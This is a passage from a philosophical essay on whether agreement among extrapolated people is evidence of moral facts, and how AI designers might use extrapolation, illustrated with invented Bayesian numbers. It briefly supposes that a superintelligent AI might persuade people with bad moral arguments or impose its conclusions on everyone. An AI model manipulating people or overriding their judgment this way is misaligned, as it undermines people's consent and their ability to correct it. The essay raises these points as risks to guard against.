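Other causes of agreement could survive extrapolation. Someone whose ancestors converted to avoid a tax may now sincerely hold the beliefs those ancestors adopted, and extrapolation would start from those beliefs. With full information, the person would learn how their ancestors came to adopt them. That might make the person reconsider, but they might also find that the beliefs fit well with everything else they think. Extrapolated people would presumably still have human emotions, and so might be drawn to the same norms because of them. And if they grew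 up together, as in CEV, each person's views might drift toward the group's, as in Sherif's experiment.

Agreement that comes from a shared cause can still be evidence for a verdict if the cause would not have produced the same agreement had the verdict been false. Everyone on a beach may agree that a ship is approaching because they all inherited human eyes, but they would not have agreed if there had been no ship. Boyd thinks evolution similarly equipped people to recognize many of their own and others' needs. If he is right, common ancestry is a reason to trust widespread agreement that hunger is bad for people. A liking for sugar also comes from common ancestry, but it is a poor guide to how much sugar people should eat.

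Railton suggests a test for moral intuitions. If we can explain why people share an intuition without giving a significant role to the mechanisms that push norms toward serving everyone's interests, he thinks we have reason to question it, "however firmly we may hold it." Norms against theft would probably pass his test, since nearly everyone has possessions to lose and can make trouble for thieves. A widely shared belief that servants should obey their masters might fail it, if people held the belief mainly because masters ran the schools.

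The method of extrapolation is another shared cause, one that the designers control. The AI in the opening example might have learned to predict people's conclusions from a library in which most of the careful arguments about animals happened to condemn farming. It might then predict that anyone who thought carefully would condemn farming. Its thousand predictions would agree, but they would be no better evidence than one, because they would all reflect the same slant in the library.

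### How much agreement adds

Invented numbers can illustrate how much a shared cause matters. Suppose we start out 50 percent confident that it is wrong to raise animals for food. If it is wrong, extrapolated people have a 0.6 probability of converging on that verdict. If it is not wrong, they have a 0.3 probability of converging on it anyway. By Bayes' theorem, our confidence after they converge should be

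(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.30 / 0.45, or about 67 percent.

Now suppose that a shared bias would lead people to this verdict with a probability of 0.6 even if the verdict were false. The probability that it is true is then 0.30 / 0.60, so their agreement leaves it at 50 percent. Extrapolating a million people instead of a thousand would not help if they all had the same bias.

Hassan says that the "mere possibility" of explaining broad patterns of convergence without moral facts is enough to undermine the realist's argument. This is true if the argument has to prove realism, but not if it only has to make realism more probable. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the bias exists. The probability of converging on a false verdict is then 0.45, halfway between 0.3 and 0.6, and agreement raises our confidence to about 57 percent. If the chance of bias is only 10 percent,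 agreement raises it to about 65 percent. We therefore have to estimate how likely the bias is, which is a reason to want the detailed history of morality that Hassan calls for.

Agreement among several extrapolations is much stronger evidence when they are independent. In the case without bias, agreement doubles the odds that the verdict is correct, because 0.6 is twice 0.3. If three extrapolations converged on the verdict, and were independent apart from the truth of the verdict, the odds would rise from 1:1 to 8:1, a probability of about 89 percent. If all three relied on the same model of human psychology, the odds might be little better than 2:1.

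Designers could make the extrapolations more independent by using separate teams and methods, and by starting with people from traditions that have had little contact. But all of these people would still share human ancestry, so if human emotions favor a verdict regardless of whether it is true, adding more cultures will not reveal this.

### What divergence would count against

Suppose instead that the thousand people remain divided after extrapolation, with some still condemning farming and others still defending it. We can use the same method to ask how much this should reduce our confidence that there is a fact about whether farming is wrong.

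We again start at 50 percent and use invented numbers. If there is no moral fact, extrapolated people diverge with a probability of 0.7. Some realists expect a moral fact to produce agreement. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* calls them "convergentist" realists, because they grant that a certain kind of disagreement would be a problem for their view. Suppose such a realist gives divergence a probability of only 0.05 if there is a fact, while a realist who rejects the convergence thesis gives it 0.4. For comparison, the last row of the table shows what follows if a moral fact would make no difference to whether people agree.

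| Probability of divergence if there is a fact | Confidence in a fact after divergence | Confidence in a fact after convergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7% | 76% |
| 0.4 | 36% | 67% |
| 0.7 | 50% | 50% |

In the first row, for example, the probability that there is a fact, given divergence, is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.7), or about 7 percent. In the second, it is 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.7), or about 36 percent. A realist who rejects the convergence thesis therefore loses some support but can still reasonably think there may be a fact. This fits Enoch's view that several arguments from disagreement challenge realism without refuting it.

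Huemer says that if divergence would be evidence against realism, then convergence would be evidence for it. Hassan denies this because convergence has so many possible arational causes. But if people must either converge or diverge, and realism makes divergence less likely, then it makes convergence more likely by the same amount. So Huemer is right, although the two results need not be equally strong evidence. In the first row of the table, divergence lowers our confidence in realism by 43 points, while convergence raises it by only 26. Hassan could consistently say that neither result is evidence, as in the last row, but anti-realists who accepted this could no longer use the argument from disagreement.

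Realists who expect less agreement cannot explain away unlimited disagreement, either. Suppose extrapolated people disagreed on five moral questions, and each was an independent test of whether moral questions have answers. With the probabilities in the second row, our confidence that moral questions have answers would fall to about 6 percent. In practice, the tests would not be fully independent. Disputes about farming, hunting and animal experiments may all come from one disagreement about the moral status of animals, and so count as little more than one test.

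Convergentists have tried to explain away actual disagreements by saying that the parties share the same values or did not form their views by the right method. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* criticizes both explanations. If a good extrapolation made people use the method realists recommend, convergentists could no longer blame the method. Divergence after extrapolation would therefore be harder for them to explain than the disagreements between northern and southern employers or between Chinese and American students.

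### What divergence means on each theory

A realist who thinks a moral fact can exist even if people's views diverge after extrapolation still has to explain why they diverge, and the explanation depends on the realist's theory.

| Theory | What divergence could mean | Does the question have a right answer? | What to investigate next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boyd | The question is indeterminate | No | Whether further facts about how human goods support one another would favor a side |
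| Boyd | Some error or social distortion remains | Yes | What each tradition has missed, and whose interests its beliefs serve |
| Brink | At least one side may be mistaken | Yes | Which side's beliefs cohere better, and what makes people flourish |
| Railton, on a person's good | Different things are good for different people | Yes, for each person | Whether people are only recommending different lives for themselves |
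| Railton, on rightness | People compare the interests at stake differently | Perhaps not in close cases | Whether one policy is better on every reasonable weighting |

Fully idealized agents would make no errors of reasoning, but an AI's extrapolation is only an estimate of what such agents would think. If the extrapolation shows disagreement, the cause might be a mistake that the AI made or failed to correct. Boyd says that a realist has to explain how inquirers are in contact with the facts and what leads them into error. Designers could ask an AI for the same kind of explanation. Learning that two groups diverge because they weigh health and autonomy differently would be much more useful than learning only that they diverge.

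Boyd also gives a reason to expect more disagreement about possibilities very different from our world. He compares goodness to a species, whose typical features and the mechanisms that hold them together can change over time. He thinks there may be no definite answer to how much these could change before it was no longer the same kind of thing, especially in imagined situations. Extrapolated people might therefore disagree about what would be good for humans who lived for 10,000 years and never needed company. Their disagreement would not be much evidence against a fact about what is good for people today.

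Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* describes a theory that resembles Yudkowsky's account of what "right" means. On this theory, if the AI extrapolates someone perfectly, the result is what "right" means for that person, not just evidence of it. If the results diverged, an AI deciding whether to close the farms would have two correct answers to two different questions.

### Choosing what to extrapolate

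If designers want evidence about moral facts, they should have the AI extrapolate people's moral beliefs instead of their wishes. If externalism is true, the two can differ even in fully informed people.

But extrapolated beliefs are a worse guide to what people would accept. If everyone came to believe that they ought to give most of their money to famine relief, many of them would still object if an AI took the money. The AI would also have to establish that people meant the same thing by "ought". Recording beliefs and wishes separately would be sensible, since designers could then at least see where the two differed.

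Designers who accepted Railton's theory could instead have the AI find out what is good for each person and then combine the results by a stated rule. It wouldn't matter if people's idealized selves recommended very different lives. A baby's good would count even though the baby has no moral beliefs to extrapolate. Zhuang asks how anyone else could know that David would enjoy a music festival, and an AI with a detailed model of David's mind might be able to tell. But it would also have to compare David's enjoyment with the annoyance of a neighbor who wanted to sleep. Railton assumes that fully informed people would make such comparisons in fairly similar ways.

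Even if they did, the designers would have to choose a rule for combining the answers. Suppose one flood defense would give three villages benefits of 9, 9 and 1, while another would give them 6, 6 and 5. The first has the larger total, 19 to 17, but the second is better under a rule that gives priority to the worst-off village. Railton's historical evidence does not support either rule over the other, so the designers would be making a moral choice that might be wrong. If they stated the rule, people in the third village could see which assumption had left them with less protection, and argue against it. They would find it much harder to criticize a verdict that emerged from a thousand simulated people growing up together.

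Alternatively, the AI could aim at moral rightness directly. Bostrom (2003) wrote in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that, to the extent that ethics is a cognitive pursuit, a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in moral thinking. The Cornell realists have reason to find this plausible, because they think learning about ethics involves learning about history, economics and psychology. Such an AI might also notice a mistake that every extrapolated person would make.

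Nobody could easily distinguish a moral discovery from a malfunction. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that in 1 case out of 100 the AI correctly concludes that everyone is mistaken about an important moral question, and in 5 cases out of 100 it goes wrong and reaches an equally surprising conclusion. A surprising conclusion would then be correct only one time in six. People could improve these odds by asking the AI for its reasons. If they understood the reasons and found them convincing, the AI would no longer be acting against everyone's judgment. But a superintelligence would probably also be better than any human at making a bad argument persuasive, which was Hassan's first worry about moral argument.

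In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argues that designers should aim for a very reliable machine that can recognize its own failings, and that it does not have to be ideal. This suggests that an AI could combine the methods by looking for moral facts directly and comparing its conclusions with people's extrapolated beliefs. It could treat any large difference as a reason to stop and investigate.

### Keeping agreement as a condition for action

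Agreement might be worth requiring before acting even if it is poor evidence of moral truth. A surgeon may know that an operation would save a patient's life, but if the patient understands this and refuses, the surgeon has no right to operate. Being correct about what is good for someone does not give a person authority over them. Similarly, an AI with power over everyone would have no right to impose its moral conclusions, even if they were all true. This matters especially to realists who expect lasting disagreement, because they think people will keep rejecting some true moral claims no matter how long the debate continues.

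In *Public policy and superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) list process, along with efficiency, allocation and population, among the considerations they think deserve extra weight in long-term AI policy. If process matters in its own right, a policy with good results could still be objectionable because of how it was adopted.

Extrapolated agreement is weaker than consent, though. A patient has not agreed to a treatment if the agreement was only simulated by a computer model. The argument from legitimacy is therefore most convincing when the extrapolated wish is close enough to what people already think that the AI could explain its plan and ask for their consent. If people would reject the plan even after an explanation, it is doubtful that agreement among their extrapolated selves makes it legitimate.

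Requiring agreement also protects people from the designers' mistakes. Suppose an AI considers 100 actions that would affect everyone, 50 right and 50 wrong. Each right action does 1 unit of good, and each wrong one does 1.5 units of harm. If the AI performed all of them, it would do 50 units of good and 75 of harm, for a net loss of 25. Given the earlier probabilities, extrapolated people would converge in favor of 30 of the right actions and 15 of the wrong ones. If the AI performed only these, it would do 30 units of good and 22.5 of harm, for a net gain of 7.5. Agreement here raises the probability that an action is right only from 50 to 67 percent, but that is enough for the AI to do more good than harm.

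The same condition would be inadequate if mistakes were worse. If each wrong action did 3 units of harm, acting on agreement would produce 30 units of good and 45 of harm, so the AI should do nothing. Requiring three independent extrapolations to agree would let through about 11 right actions and 1 wrong one, for a net gain of about 7. Designers therefore have reason to require more independent agreement before an AI does something irreversible.

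This protection fails if the mistake is in the method. Suppose that for each of four groups, the AI has a 10 percent chance of wrongly concluding that the group would approve of a harmful plan. The chance that it makes all four errors is 1 in 10,000 if they are independent, but 1 in 10 if they all come from a single flaw in how it models human beings.

The condition also doesn't protect anyone whose interests the parties agree to ignore. Yudkowsky acknowledged this when he imagined people voting to let others torture innocent beings. And the calculation assumed that doing nothing causes no harm, which is false in a famine. These are good reasons to add other conditions and to vary how much agreement is required. An AI could refuse some plans even if everyone approved of them, and it could require less agreement to deliver food in an emergency than to rewrite a constitution.

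### Moral facts that no procedure can detect

A critic may think that moral realism without convergence is useless to anyone building an AI. If fully informed people who reasoned perfectly would not agree about a moral fact, it may seem that no procedure could detect that fact, so an AI could not act on it.

People can disagree about a fact that some procedure would detect. If three laboratories report different radioactivity figures for the same sample, one may still have a working counter, and the physicists can find out which by testing the counters on a sample of known activity. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019) explains that for Brink, people learn objective moral facts by studying human flourishing with the normal tools of the social sciences. According to Railton, a society that neglects some people's interests may face unrest, rely on certain kinds of repression,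 and fail to develop its members' abilities. An AI could look for these signs even if extrapolated people would never agree about whether the society was just.

These methods work only if a naturalistic theory of this kind is true, and morality has no equivalent of the sample with a known activity that both naturalists and Kantians would accept as a test. An AI that relied on these methods would therefore be taking a side in moral philosophy, but so would an AI that treated extrapolated wishes as the final standard.

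If no procedure could detect a moral fact, that fact could not guide an AI or a person, but it could still exist. The number of dinosaurs alive at a particular moment 100 million years ago was either odd or even, although nobody will ever find out which. But a completely undetectable moral fact would not be much like the facts that Boyd, Sturgeon and Railton believe in. They think there are moral facts partly because such facts help to explain what happens, and whatever has effects can in principle leave evidence.

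The possibility of a moral fact that nobody has detected yet can affect what an AI should do. Suppose extrapolated people would disagree about whether to flood a valley for a dam. If the question has no determinate answer, a vote is a reasonable way to settle it, and further inquiry may have little point. If one side may be right, people have a reason to wait, because they could still build the dam after learning more but could not restore the valley after flooding it. How long they should wait depends on how badly they need the water and whether anyone can say what further evidence to look for.
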